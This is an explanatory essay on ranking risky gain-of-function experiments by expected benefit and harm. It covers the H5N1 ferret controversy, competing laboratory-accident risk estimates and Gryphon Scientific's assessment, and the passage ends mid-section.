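# Ranking Risky Research Experiments by Expected Benefit and Expected Risk

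## Why compare experiments by risk and benefit

Some scientific experiments could help prevent a catastrophe but could also cause one. The standard example is research that makes a dangerous virus more contagious to learn how a pandemic might start. Such work is a form of dual-use research, whose results could help or harm depending on who uses them. Funders and governments have to choose which of these experiments should go ahead. One way is to estimate how much good and harm each experiment is likely to do and rank them accordingly.

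The modern dispute over this approach began in 2011, when two teams submitted papers on H5N1 bird flu to *Science* and *Nature*. Ron Fouchier led one at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin-Madison. Each team had produced a virus that could pass through the air between ferrets, which researchers commonly use to model how influenza spreads among people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread between people. The teams wanted to know whether it could gain that ability in nature.

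Their work was gain-of-function research, a broad term for research that gives an organism new or stronger properties. Only a small part of such research makes pathogens more dangerous. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) recounts what followed. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, first recommended that the journals publish the papers without the details that would help someone misuse them. In March 2012 it reversed itself and backed full publication of revised versions, unanimously for one paper and by 12 votes to 6 for the other. Meanwhile, the researchers agreed to pause similar work for 60 days, then extended the pause to about a year. The viruses already existed when the board met. It could advise on publication, but no comparable review had considered whether to do the experiments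 at all.

Defenders of the experiments said that the results would help health agencies spot dangerous strains early and help companies prepare vaccines. Critics doubted both benefits and feared that the research would start a pandemic. *Gain-of-Function Research* (Selgelid, 2016), an ethical analysis that the US National Institutes of Health commissioned, reports an exchange that shows how closely the estimates of benefit and risk are linked. Critics argued that the findings were of little use because a virus that spreads among ferrets might not spread among humans. The microbiologists Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall replied that the same doubt also lowers the estimated risk.

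Rival groups of scientists hardened these positions in 2014, after several safety lapses at US government laboratories. The Cambridge Working Group called for a halt to creating potential pandemic pathogens until someone had quantitatively and objectively assessed the risks, benefits and safer alternatives. Scientists for Science, whose members included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that researchers could do the work safely and that its benefits were hard to foresee. COVID-19 did not settle the dispute; in *Rethinking Gain-of-Function Experiments in the Context of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Imperiale and Casadevall (2020) thought that the pandemic had supported some of each side's arguments.

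### Expected harm and expected benefit

The expected harm of an experiment is the sum, over its possible bad outcomes, of each outcome's probability times the size of its harm, for example in deaths. Expected benefit is the same sum over the good outcomes, counting only benefits that would not have happened without the experiment.

In *Ethical and Philosophical Considerations for Gain-of-Function Policy*, Evans (2018) uses invented numbers to describe an experiment with a 90% chance of leading to a vaccine that saves 10 million people and a 0.01% chance of starting a pandemic that kills 1 billion.

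- Expected benefit: 0.9 × 10,000,000 = 9,000,000 lives saved
- Expected harm: 0.0001 × 1,000,000,000 = 100,000 lives lost
- Net expected benefit: 8,900,000 lives

Because only outcomes that would not have happened anyway count, a vaccine that another laboratory would have produced in the same month adds nothing to an experiment's expected benefit. Epstein makes the related point that research on viruses very unlikely to arise naturally has little protective value, because the research itself is the only likely source of the disease.

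Selgelid's own example, also invented, includes the natural threat. Without the experiment, H5N1 has a 10% chance of causing a natural pandemic that kills 100 million people. With it, the chance is the same, but half the time better control measures hold the toll to 40 million. Against that stands a 1.1% chance that an accident or an attack starts a pandemic, which in the worst case kills 2.5 billion. Selgelid adds everything up to 9,660,000 expected deaths with the experiment and 10,000,000 without. Regrouping his figures separates the benefit from the harm:

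| Source of expected deaths | Without the experiment | With the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Natural pandemic | 10,000,000 | 7,000,000 |
| Pandemic from accident or misuse | 0 | 2,660,000 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | 9,660,000 |

The experiment's expected benefit exceeds its expected harm by 340,000 lives. But 1,900,000 of the expected deaths come from the two worst outcomes, which together have a probability of one in a thousand. If that probability were a fifth higher, the expected harm would exceed the expected benefit.

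Selgelid uses the example to question the rule of always picking the option with the better expected result. Few people would stake their house on a die roll that favoured them by 83 cents on average, and a government might likewise refuse any real chance of 2.5 billion deaths. Choosing the option with the least bad worst case is also flawed, because it ignores probabilities and lost benefits. Selgelid concludes that reasonable people can differ over how much risk to accept, and that policy in a democracy should follow the public's attitude to risk.

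Analysts must choose even the unit in which they measure harm. At a 2014 workshop summarised in the National Academies' *Potential Risks and Benefits of Gain-of-Function Research* (2015), the risk researcher Baruch Fischhoff pointed out that they can count deaths or years of life lost. Counting years of life lost gives more weight to the young, and data can't determine which measure is right.

### Accidents and misuse

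An experiment can harm the public in two ways. Biosafety risk is the risk of accidental infection or release. Biosecurity risk is the risk that someone deliberately misuses the material or the findings.

The advisory board first objected to the ferret papers mainly on biosecurity grounds, according to the article *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. Board members feared that a full account would let someone skip years of work, as Science News' *Designer Flu* reported at the time. Accidents were a secondary worry at first and became central only later in the debate. Laboratories had caused outbreaks before. The last known smallpox cases, in Birmingham in 1978, began with an infection from a laboratory that studied the virus. An accident with a potential pandemic pathogen could spread disease worldwide, whereas anthrax can kill the person who handles it carelessly but does not go on to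 spread around the world.

Analysts can estimate the risk of an accident from records of past laboratory accidents and models of how disease spreads, but the risk of misuse depends on the intentions and skills of unidentified people. The two risks also need different remedies. Better containment makes an accident less likely but does little to prevent misuse of a published method. Withholding the method does not reduce the risk that the stored virus escapes, though it may discourage other, less careful laboratories from making their own.

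### Approving one experiment and ranking many

Reviewers who approve or reject a single experiment judge it against a fixed standard. In 2013, for example, the US Department of Health and Human Services set seven conditions that every proposal for H5N1 research had to meet. When reviewers rank experiments, they compare them with each other, and an experiment that looks good alone can rank poorly.

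Evans shows this by adding a second experiment to his example. It has the same probabilities, but its vaccine would save 9.9 million people and its pandemic would kill 10 million. The expected benefit is now 8,910,000 lives and the expected harm only 1,000, for a net benefit of 8,909,000. A reviewer who saw only the first experiment would approve it on the strength of nearly 9 million lives saved. Next to the second, it offers 90,000 more lives saved at the price of 99,000 more deaths, and so it is worse by 9,000. (Evans prints 9,090, a slip.)

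A risky experiment is fairly compared with the safest experiment that could answer the same question, because comparing it with doing nothing credits it with benefits that the safer one would also have brought. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, reach the same conclusion from the Nuremberg Code, the post-war rules for research on human subjects, which allow a dangerous experiment only if no other method would yield its results. They argue that the principle applies with even more force when the people at risk are the general public. They count only the marginal benefit, the part that safer approaches could not supply. They expected influenza experiments like the ferret studies to fail this test, but called for a full assessment to check.

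The 2013 conditions already included a version of this test. They required that there be no feasible, less risky way to answer the same scientific question. Evans thinks almost any experiment can meet this condition, because a different method nearly always answers a slightly different question, and a researcher can then truthfully say that no alternative exists. Supporters of the ferret experiments made a similar argument when they said that only making the virus could prove that H5N1 could spread between mammals. Evans would compare experiments that serve the same purpose, such as developing a better vaccine, even if they answer different questions. He responds to the objection that scientists should choose their own questions by saying that funders already decide which questions get money.

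His wider test seems better for public health, because people value these experiments mainly for what they might prevent. It is also harder to apply, since someone has to define the purpose and judge how well each experiment would serve it. *A Framework for Tomorrow's Pathogen Research* (2024), by a task force of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, recommends that researchers use safer stand-ins for pandemic pathogens wherever feasible.

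Science funders have limited money, so they already compare grant proposals and reject most of them. Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie (2017) observe in *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* that reviewers weigh scientific promise against the cost to the funder but mostly leave out the risk to the public. Ranking experiments by expected harm and benefit would add that risk to the comparison.

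Selgelid gives an ethical reason for thinking in degrees. He places experiments on a spectrum from the most acceptable to the least, judging each along eight dimensions:

- the importance of the research question
- the prospect that the benefits will outweigh the risks
- how far the researchers have minimised the risks
- how manageable the remaining risks are
- how fairly the risks and benefits fall on different people
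- how far the decision reflects the public's values
- the quality of the evidence
- acceptance in other countries

Strength on one dimension can make up for weakness on another, which a list of strict conditions does not allow. The spectrum gives clear guidance at its two ends, but cases in the middle require judgement. Selgelid offers no formula for combining the eight dimensions and doubts that anyone could justify one.

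### The proposal to seek consensus

Experts disagree about the numbers needed to rank experiments by risk and benefit. Jonas Sandbrink addressed this problem in "New ideas for mitigating biotechnology misuse", a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to use evidence to do as much good as they can. The third of his four ideas is titled "Consensus-finding on risks and benefits of research".

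Sandbrink argues that the gain-of-function debate has stalled partly because researchers disagree about the risks and benefits. He would still calculate an experiment's expected value, by pooling the opinions of different experts into one estimate. He suggests using Pol.is, a platform on which people vote on one another's comments while an algorithm looks for points of agreement. Discussions there could produce guidance on whether a project should go ahead, and in what form. They could also produce a ranking of research categories by benefit and risk, which funders could consult when they compare proposals. He suggests starting with trials on effective altruism projects and funding decisions, and perhaps building a permanent hub later.

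The proposal is a sketch. Sandbrink says he spent less than 20 hours on each idea, and he warns that some versions of this one might do more harm than good. The proposal also conflates pooling estimates, which produces a number such as the probability of an accident, with voting on comments, which produces a list of statements that most people accept. A group could agree that an experiment is "too risky" while its members have very different probabilities in mind.

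Experts may struggle to agree. A commenter under the post cited a 2021 World Health Organization exercise in which experts scored issues from 1 to 100 for impact and plausibility. Scores for one issue, the lack of a global framework on worrying dual-use research, seemed to range from 1 to 99.

Evans had already called for research that would sort experiments into low, medium and high risk and spell out when each kind is justified, building up something like case law. He suggested two reference points. Studies to develop an animal model for the coronavirus disease MERS, which the US government let continue after pausing funds for such work in 2014, were arguably justified, while an experiment that made a bird flu virus never recorded in mammals spread between them was arguably not. Sandbrink adds a way for many experts to do the sorting together.

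Put in order, the method has five steps:

1. **Estimate the harm.** List the ways in which the experiment could cause harm, through accident and through misuse, and give each a probability and a size.
2. **Estimate the benefit.** Count only what the safest alternative would not deliver. This is usually the harder half: when Gryphon Scientific assessed gain-of-function research for the US government in 2016, it put numbers on many of the risks but described the benefits only in words.
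3. **Combine the two.** Choose a common unit, decide how much extra weight the worst outcomes deserve, and put the experiments in order.
4. **Pool the judgements.** Collect estimates from many experts, merge them, and keep a record of where they disagree.
5. **Decide.** Funders and officials choose what to support or to change. Fischhoff told the 2014 workshop that anyone who expected a risk-benefit analysis to make this choice for the country was deluding themselves. He thought it would do more good as a guide to redesigning experiments so that they carry less risk and bring more benefit.

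## Estimating the harm from accidents and misuse

A laboratory accident causes a pandemic only if several things happen in turn. A worker has to catch the virus, and the infection has to spread from the worker and escape control. How many people then die depends on the virus. Analysts estimate each link separately and multiply the results:

Expected deaths per laboratory-year = chance of a laboratory infection × chance that the infection starts a pandemic × deaths in the pandemic

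Suppose that a laboratory has a 0.2% chance of an infection each year, that one infection in ten starts a pandemic, and that the pandemic kills 10 million people. The expected harm is then 0.002 × 0.1 × 10,000,000 = 2,000 deaths per laboratory-year (one laboratory working for one year). These inputs are illustrative, though the first two are close to published estimates. The result is an average over many years in which no pandemic occurs and a few in which one does. In 10,000 laboratory-years, there would be about two pandemics, each killing 10 million people.

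Small yearly risks add up over a research programme. Lipsitch and Galvani calculated that ten laboratories, each with a 0.2% chance of an infection per year, would have a nearly 20% chance of at least one infection in a decade. (The chance of no infections in 100 laboratory-years is 0.998 to the power of 100, or 82%.) If we assume, for illustration, that an infection has a one-in-ten chance of starting a pandemic, the whole programme has about a 2% chance of starting one.

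Errors in the inputs multiply too, so if all three are ten times too high, the estimate of expected harm is a thousand times too high. Scientists using this method and some of the same data have published probabilities of a laboratory-made pandemic that differ by a factor of about 40 million.

### Estimates from accident records

Shortly after the US government paused funding for some gain-of-function research in 2014, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby published *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), which gave an example of the calculation they wanted officials to do in full. They took their main infection rate from US reports on select agents, the dangerous pathogens and toxins that laboratories must register to hold. From 2004 to 2010, the reports recorded four infections in about 2,044 laboratory-years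 at biosafety level 3, the second-strictest of four levels of containment, or roughly 0.2% per laboratory-year. Their second source was NIAID, the US government's infectious disease institute, whose level 3 laboratories recorded three accidental infections in 634,500 hours of work between 1982 and 2003, or about one for every 100 people working full time for a year.

Lipsitch and Inglesby cited a simulation in which an infected laboratory worker had a 10–20% chance of setting off uncontrolled spread. Simpler models gave estimates from 5% to 60%. Multiplying the wider range by the annual infection rate of 0.2% gave a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of causing a pandemic per laboratory-year.

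Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that the pandemic would infect 24% to 38% of the world's 7 billion people, as earlier influenza pandemics had, and kill between 1% and 60% of those infected. The upper figure is close to the death rate among known human cases of H5N1, and the lower figure represents a greatly weakened virus. The article originally estimated 2 million to 1.4 billion deaths. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Erratum for Lipsitch and Inglesby*, corrected this to between 20 million and 1.6 billion, or an expected 2,000 to 1.6 million deaths per laboratory-year.

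The high end of that range is 800 times the low end. Uncertainty about the death toll contributes a factor of 80, and uncertainty about the probability contributes a factor of ten. Better accident records would therefore narrow the range only a little. Most of the uncertainty is about how deadly a new virus would be in people, which researchers cannot ethically test.

Lipsitch and Inglesby listed reasons the estimate might be too high. Most laboratories doing this work take precautions beyond the level 3 standard, vaccines and antiviral drugs might protect the staff, and a virus that spreads among ferrets might not spread among people. They also gave reasons it might be too low. All four infections happened at level 3, but the 2,044 laboratory-years include work at levels 2 and 4, because nobody had published separate figures. Laboratories in some other countries follow looser standards than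 American ones. The calculation also counts only deaths, not nonfatal illness or economic damage.

Lynn Klotz, a physical biochemist at the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, extended the records to 2017. In *The Potential Pandemic Influenza Research Enterprise*, Klotz counted only infections that at first went undetected or unreported, since a worker with such an infection can carry it home. Select-agent reports from 2003 to 2017 described ten clear cases and four doubtful ones over 4,067 facility-years, a rate of 0.25% to 0.34% per facility per year. A facility can contain several laboratories. The rate is close to Lipsitch and Inglesby's, as expected, because the two counts share several years of the same reports.

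A second set of records gave a much higher rate. Klotz obtained 187 incident reports that laboratories had sent to the US National Institutes of Health, and found 13 such infections. Counting each facility only for the years in which it had been reporting gave a rate of 2.8% a year. Some facilities may have started to report only after a serious accident, which would inflate the rate, so Klotz also counted every facility from 2004 onwards. This gave 1.6%, still about five times the rate in the select-agent data. Klotz could not explain the difference. Four of the 13 infections were latent tuberculosis, which may be easier to catch in a laboratory than most diseases, and laboratories that hold select agents may be more careful because the FBI helps to enforce the rules.

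Klotz used the lowest rate for the rest of the calculation. He assumed a 15% chance that a release would start a pandemic, based on published models whose estimates ranged from 5% to 40%. He also assumed that the pandemic would infect 15% of the world and kill 2% of those infected, or 23 million people. The expected harm was 8,700 deaths per facility-year. When he replaced the 23 million deaths with 290,000, the low end of the yearly toll from seasonal influenza, the expected harm fell to 109 deaths per facility-year.

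Klotz also estimated the risk for the field as a whole. A literature search found at least 14 facilities worldwide that had published work on the kinds of influenza virus he worried about most. Assuming the lowest infection rate, the chance of at least one release among them in five years was 16%, and the chance of a pandemic was about 2.4%. Klotz thought this far too high, and pointed out that no board reviewing research on human subjects would approve a study it expected to kill a hundred people.

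### Fouchier's estimate

Ron Fouchier, whose laboratory had made one of the disputed viruses, objected that these estimates applied average accident rates to a laboratory that was much safer than average. In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, he started from the same select-agent reports and lowered the estimated risk for each safety measure at Erasmus Medical Center. He concluded that the laboratory, which ten people were allowed to enter, would cause an infection that spread to others less than once in 33 billion years.

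| | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Klotz | Fouchier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of infection per year | 0.2% | 0.25% | below 0.0001% |
| Chance that the infection spreads | 5–60% | 15% | below 0.00025–0.003% |
| Deaths in a pandemic | 20 million–1.6 billion | 23 million | no figure |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000–1.6 million | 8,700 | no figure |

Fouchier called the assumed death tolls unrealistic but did not offer his own. His probabilities are so low that the toll makes little difference, since even assuming 1.6 billion deaths, the expected harm would be about 0.05 deaths per laboratory-year.

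The gap between his probability and that of Lipsitch and Inglesby is a factor of about 40 million, and it breaks down as follows:

| Fouchier's adjustment | Risk divided by | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate for viruses, counted per worker | 14 | No viral infections in the US reports |
| Airtight cabinets, training, work in pairs | 10 | Assumption |
| Vaccinated staff | 3 | Vaccine about 65% effective |
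| Antiviral drugs after an exposure | 5 | Drugs about 80% effective |
| Treated and vaccinated workers shed less virus | 100 | Assumption, citing earlier studies |
| Quarantine after an exposure | 100 | About 100 contacts cut to one or none |
| Virus adapted to ferrets, not people | 2 | Assumption |

The two factors of 100 account for most of the gap between the estimates, and neither is based on records of what happened after real laboratory infections. Without them, Fouchier's estimate would still be 4,000 times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's, so no single input explains the disagreement.

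Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, answered almost every line of Fouchier's calculation, starting with the base rate. Fouchier had reasoned that if the reports contained no viral infections, the rate must be below one divided by the total number of years observed. But a somewhat higher rate could also, by luck, produce no infections over that period. The usual statistical rule puts the upper limit on the rate, with 95% confidence, at three divided by the number of years. If all 2,044 laboratory-years had been spent on viruses, that limit would be 0.15% a year, not much below the 0.2% that Fouchier wanted to replace. Many of those years were spent on bacteria, so the true limit is higher. Lipsitch and Inglesby also knew of no evidence that virology laboratories have fewer accidents than bacteriology laboratories.

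Fouchier was right that the US cases were poor proxies for influenza. Those infections were bacterial, as were all the infections in Klotz's longer select-agent count. But viruses also escape from laboratories, and Lipsitch and Inglesby cited infections in or from high-containment laboratories in China, Singapore, Taiwan, Russia and the United Kingdom. The Undark article *The Challenges of Calculating a Lab Leak Risk* reported that SARS viruses had escaped from laboratories at least five times in 20 years.

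Counting per worker also lowered Fouchier's estimate. The select-agent reports cover about 70,000 person-years, but that figure includes everyone permitted to enter a laboratory, many of whom may seldom have done so, whereas NIAID counted hours of actual work. The four level 3 infections in the select-agent reports come to one per 17,500 person-years, compared with about one per 100 at NIAID. Practice may have improved since the earlier NIAID data, as Fouchier suggested when he preferred the newer reports, but an improvement of more than a hundredfold seems unlikely.

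Lipsitch and Inglesby accepted that the extra precautions at Erasmus justified some reduction in the estimated risk, but called the factor of ten arbitrary. They thought Fouchier had counted some of the benefit of vaccines and drugs twice, because workers in many of the laboratories behind the 0.2% rate already had them. For the first factor of 100, they estimated that vaccination and prompt treatment would make an infected worker five to eight times less infectious. Even that estimate assumed that the vaccine and drugs would work against a virus that did not yet exist when someone had to decide whether to do the experiment.

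Several of Fouchier's factors also fail together, but multiplying them treats their failures as independent. Quarantine and prompt treatment both depend on someone noticing the exposure. If one infection in twenty goes unnoticed, the two measures combined cannot reduce the risk more than twentyfold, however well they work in the other nineteen cases. Laboratories have missed infections before, and in many past cases investigators never found the cause.

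Precautions in one laboratory also do not protect people in another. In three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention shortly before the exchange, staff sent dangerous material out of a high-containment laboratory because they believed it was harmless. One shipment contained a dangerous influenza virus that nobody knew was there, so the recipients had no reason to take the special precautions an Erasmus worker would take.

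For his last adjustment, Fouchier argued that a virus adapted to ferrets would probably spread less well in people and be less deadly than critics assumed. Yet he had earlier called the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". The claim that it is mild in people would also need better evidence. None of six ferrets that caught the engineered virus through the air died, but with so few animals the true death rate could still be as high as 46%. Lipsitch and Inglesby suggested expressing this uncertainty as a probability, so that if one in four such experiments produced a virus dangerous to people, the risk would be a quarter of their estimate.

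Their objections are strong enough to rule out Fouchier's figure as a working estimate. Anyone claiming one event in 33 billion years also has to allow for model error, the possibility that the argument behind the number is wrong. But Fouchier was right to ask for estimates specific to each laboratory. Lipsitch and Inglesby agreed that precautions matter and wanted impartial assessors to decide how much they matter. Klotz used Fouchier's factor of ten in his calculation and still got a 1.7% chance of a release from the 14 facilities in five years.

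The historical evidence is also disputed. Lipsitch and Galvani noted that the H1N1 influenza strain that circulated from 1977 to 2009 probably came from a laboratory accident. Fouchier replied that nobody knows what happened in 1977, and that influenza researchers at the time used little containment and tested live strains on people, so we can learn little from the case about a modern level 3 laboratory. He also considered a natural influenza pandemic orders of magnitude more likely than one from a laboratory, since influenza pandemics have arisen about every 30 years, a chance of roughly 3% a year. By Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures, however, Klotz's 14 facilities would add a pandemic risk of 0.14% to 1.4% a year, and the upper end is nearly half the natural risk.

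### What the accident records leave out

All these estimates depend on records that laboratories keep unevenly. Federal select-agent reports describe infections only briefly, and in several cases Klotz had to guess whether the worker had left the building before anyone noticed the infection. Reports to the National Institutes of Health contain far more detail, but for years facilities sent them irregularly, and Klotz needed a freedom of information request to get them.

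The records are more useful for showing why accidents happen. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Supplementary material for “Human error in high-biocontainment labs”* (2019) sorted incidents reported to Congress for 2009 to 2015 into seven categories and attributed 79.3% of them to human error. Spills were the largest category. It counted every failure of protective equipment as an equipment fault, even though some workers may have worn theirs wrongly, so the true share of human error could be higher. This large share weakens the case for expecting better cabinets and air filters to greatly reduce accidents.

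Analysts know little about how often laboratory workers make mistakes. In *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*, Ritterson and Casagrande (2017) describe how their firm, Gryphon Scientific, assessed gain-of-function research for the US government. They found only one source that had measured human error in biological laboratories, and had to borrow most error rates from aerospace and nuclear power. They estimated that staff were about 30 times more likely to respond wrongly to an airflow alarm than the exhaust fan was to fail.

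The United States had no complete system for recording laboratory accidents and near misses, and did not know how many high-containment laboratories it had. Ritterson and Casagrande wanted a national database like the one that American aviation set up after a crash near Washington killed 92 people in 1974. Another airline's crew had nearly crashed for the same reason weeks before, but the warning had not reached the rest of the industry. The government's biosecurity advisory board recommended such a database for laboratories, but the White House guidance that followed in January 2017 did not provide for one.

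Undark reported that by 2022 Casagrande's team was measuring errors by watching people work in clinics and simulated laboratories. They counted spills and checked how often people washed their hands before leaving. These observations could provide a better infection rate for the first link of the chain. They are less likely to capture rare and serious lapses, such as a worker who travels after being told to stay at home.

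### Gryphon's comparative assessment

The government had asked Gryphon for an absolute estimate of the risk of an accident. Because so much data was missing, the firm instead estimated how much modifying a virus changes the risk compared with similar work on unmodified strains. Casagrande (2016), in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, presented the results to the advisory board. The eight-month study covered accidents, misuse and benefits. The next section discusses the benefits.

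Comparing modified strains with unmodified ones avoids some of the dispute between Fouchier and his critics. Suppose nobody knows whether a laboratory's chance of an infection is 0.01% or 1% a year. If a modification leaves that chance unchanged but doubles the chance that an infection spreads, it doubles the risk of a pandemic in either case, because the unknown infection rate cancels out. Unmodified strains were also a sensible baseline because many of the safer alternatives to gain-of-function research use them.

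Gryphon's analysts modeled accidents with fault trees, which are diagrams showing the combinations of failures that could let a virus escape and the probability of each failure. They interviewed laboratory staff to learn how often researchers did certain experiments and how much virus they handled. They used other models to estimate whether an infection would grow into a local outbreak, whether the outbreak would escape control, and how many people would fall ill or die around the world. The analysts ran the accident models many times with inputs drawn from plausible ranges to see how much the results varied.

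Of the combinations of traits that Gryphon examined, the most dangerous was in an influenza virus that spread as well as a pandemic strain and killed at least 5% of the people it infected. Such a virus would pose a greater risk of a global pandemic than any known natural strain. Every other combination posed less risk than the unmodified 1918 influenza virus, which researchers already handled.

The effect of a modification depended heavily on the virus:

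- **Avian influenza:** Better transmission between people could raise the risk significantly, because natural strains spread too poorly to cause a global outbreak. Gryphon found no other modification that raised it.
- **Coronaviruses:** Better transmission again mattered most. The SARS virus would need only a modest increase to pose a significant risk of a pandemic, and the MERS virus a larger one.
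- **Pandemic influenza:** These strains already spread so well that only resistance to antiviral drugs added much risk, and only in rich countries with large stocks of the drugs.
- **Seasonal influenza:** The risk came from strains that had not circulated recently, against which fewer people would be immune. Making such a strain deadlier or more contagious raised the risk further.

Stricter containment could offset part of the added risk. Gryphon estimated that work with pandemic influenza at biosafety level 3 was about a tenth as likely to cause an infection as work with seasonal influenza at level 2. It concluded that moving experiments on modified seasonal strains to level 3 might compensate for the added risk.

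These results show that the label "gain-of-function" is a poor guide to danger. The same change can matter greatly in one virus and hardly at all in another, so a ranking has to be based on the virus and the new trait together. But Gryphon could not say how much a particular experiment would raise transmission among people, because an increase measured in ferrets does not translate into a known increase in humans. Gryphon could identify which traits would be dangerous more reliably than which experiments would produce them.

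Another limit of a relative measure is that reviewers can use it to rank experiments by risk but cannot subtract a ratio from a number of lives saved. Doubling a negligible risk may be acceptable when doubling a serious one is not. Ritterson and Casagrande admitted that the lack of absolute numbers left open how much risk was acceptable to begin with and distracted from the policy debate.

Gryphon published a few absolute figures but warned against relying on them. According to Undark, Gryphon estimated that US influenza and coronavirus laboratories could expect an accidental infection every 3 to 8.5 years, and that about one infection in 250 would lead to a global pandemic. These rates imply a pandemic from such laboratories every 750 to 2,100 years. Klotz's figures imply one about every 200 years from his 14 facilities. The comparison is rough because the two estimates cover different laboratories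 and viruses, but both intervals are far shorter than 33 billion years.

Klotz thought the data were good enough for a specific estimate, while Casagrande still thought absolute figures were a bad idea. Baruch Fischhoff, who advised the government on the process, called Gryphon's work conscientious but impossible to audit in practice. The report ran to 1,021 pages, and one of its models included the volume of air that a duck breathes each minute. Casagrande came to agree that the report was too complex, and wondered whether two pages on the main risks and benefits would have had more influence. Anyone who ranks experiments with such a model needs to show which few inputs determine the order, so that other experts can challenge those inputs.

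### Estimating the risk of misuse

Lipsitch and Inglesby left misuse out of their calculation but wanted the government's assessment to include it. They were concerned that someone could steal a virus from the laboratory that made it, or that a scientist elsewhere could recreate it from the published findings. They noted that scientists had used pathogens from their own laboratories to cause harm before, so the probability was not zero. Inglesby and Relman (2016), in *How likely is it that biological agents will be used deliberately*, complained that such misuse had received little attention in the debate.

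The accident chain is hard to apply to misuse. Laboratory infections are rare, but enough have occurred to estimate a rate per laboratory-year. Deliberate attacks with a contagious virus are rarer still, and plans that failed or that nobody discovered are missing from the record. Attackers choose their targets and adapt to safeguards, so a past rate may not hold. Laboratory-years are also the wrong denominator for misuse of a publication, because the misuse can happen anywhere and decades later.

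Gryphon therefore assessed misuse only semi-quantitatively. For attacks on laboratories, its analysts reviewed past incidents and existing security measures to decide which threats were plausible, but did not estimate how often each would happen. They modelled how much worse the consequences of an attack would be with a modified virus than with an unmodified one. The traits that made accidents more dangerous mostly made attacks more dangerous too, because once a contagious virus is spreading, it matters little how the first person caught it.

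A first infection is much more likely to start an outbreak if it comes from an attack than from a laboratory accident. Laboratories monitor their workers' health and isolate those who may have been infected, but no one does this for a member of the public whom an attacker secretly infects. Casagrande reported that one such attack every 50 to 200 years would match the entire risk from accidents. Given how often similar thefts had occurred, he concluded that security deserved as much attention as safety.

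This break-even figure is useful because nobody can measure the probability of an attack, but people can discuss whether attacks are likely to be more or less frequent than a given rate. Misuse is the greater concern for someone who expects attacks more often than once in 50 years, and accidents are for someone who expects fewer than one in 200 years. The figure depends on the accident rate, which is uncertain. If the true rate of laboratory infections were ten times lower, one attack every 500 to 2,000 years would be enough for misuse to match the expected harm from accidents.

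Gryphon assessed the misuse of published findings separately and qualitatively. It asked whether a result would help someone cause harm, whether similar methods had already been published, how much skill those methods required, and who might have both the ability and the motive to use them. It found little remaining risk for influenza, because scientists had already published most of the relevant methods. It found more remaining risk for coronaviruses, although a lack of suitable animal models limited that research.

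As with expected benefit, an estimate of harm should count only the difference that a paper makes and leave out any danger that earlier papers created. Applied strictly, this rule makes every paper after the first look harmless, even though a later paper can do harm by making a difficult method easier or drawing attention to one that few people had noticed. Gryphon partly accounted for this by considering how simple the published methods were. The rule also assigns most of the expected harm to the first experiment in a line of research, which is the one reviewers know least about.

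Where records are lacking, analysts can ask experts, for example through a Delphi study. Participants in such a study answer anonymously over several rounds and see the group's answers between rounds. Their estimates may still range widely. To rank an experiment, reviewers need to know how much it would add to the threat of biological weapons, not only how large that threat is in general.

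## Estimating the benefit of an experiment

Few risky experiments save lives directly. A laboratory that learns how a virus might change has produced knowledge, and other people must then turn it into a vaccine, a drug or an earlier warning, often years later. Even if they do, the experiment earns credit only for what no safer study would have given them. The expected benefit is therefore a chain, like the one for accidents:

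Expected benefit = chance of a usable result × chance that someone acts on it × harm averted × share not obtainable otherwise

Take an invented project whose researchers want to learn which changes would let an animal influenza virus spread among people. Health agencies could then watch for those changes and stock a vaccine early. Suppose that:

- the project has a 50% chance of producing a usable result
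- there is a 20% chance that agencies act on it
- the virus has a 2% chance of causing a pandemic within 20 years, the pandemic would kill 10 million people, and the vaccine would prevent a tenth of the deaths, so that acting averts 0.02 × 10,000,000 × 0.1 = 20,000 deaths on average
- safer studies would provide three quarters of this benefit anyway, which leaves 25%

The expected benefit is 0.5 × 0.2 × 20,000 × 0.25 = 500 lives. The researchers could truthfully write in a grant application that their work might save a million lives, because the vaccine would save that many if the pandemic came. That figure is 2,000 times the expected benefit. If the project took a year in a laboratory with an expected harm of 2,000 deaths per laboratory-year, the illustrative figure used earlier for accidents, its expected harm would be four times its expected benefit.

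The last factor often depends on timing. If a safer study would give the same result two years later, the risky experiment provides only two years of extra protection, about a tenth of the 20-year total.

Analysts can check an assumed infection rate against accident records, but they have little data on how often health agencies act on a laboratory finding or what the agencies would have done without it. Greene and Casagrande (2022), in *A Simple Benefit Assessment Framework to Support Decisions on Human Pathogen Research*, observe that experts mostly argue for the benefits in words and seldom estimate the number of lives saved. Outsiders cannot easily check such arguments, and experts who disagree, as they did over whether gain-of-function research helps to develop vaccines and drugs, have no obvious way to settle the matter.

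### Gryphon's comparison with other methods

Gryphon Scientific compared the benefits of gain-of-function research with what other methods could achieve. Its staff reviewed the literature on the controversy, listed the arguments on both sides, contacted every author who had made them, and tried to confirm or refute each one. They also interviewed researchers and people who worked on vaccines, drugs and disease surveillance.

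Gryphon Scientific's *Interview Guides for Risk and Benefit Analysis of Gain-of-Function Research* (2016) cover most of the chain from experiment to health benefit. Interviewers asked whether another approach would give the same knowledge, and as conclusively and quickly. They also asked how health agencies used the findings, whether a benefit depended on other scientific advances or on non-scientific factors, and what might limit its final effect on health. But they asked for descriptions rather than probabilities, so nobody could multiply the answers together.

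The value of a modification turned out to depend on its purpose, as Casagrande reported to the advisory board:

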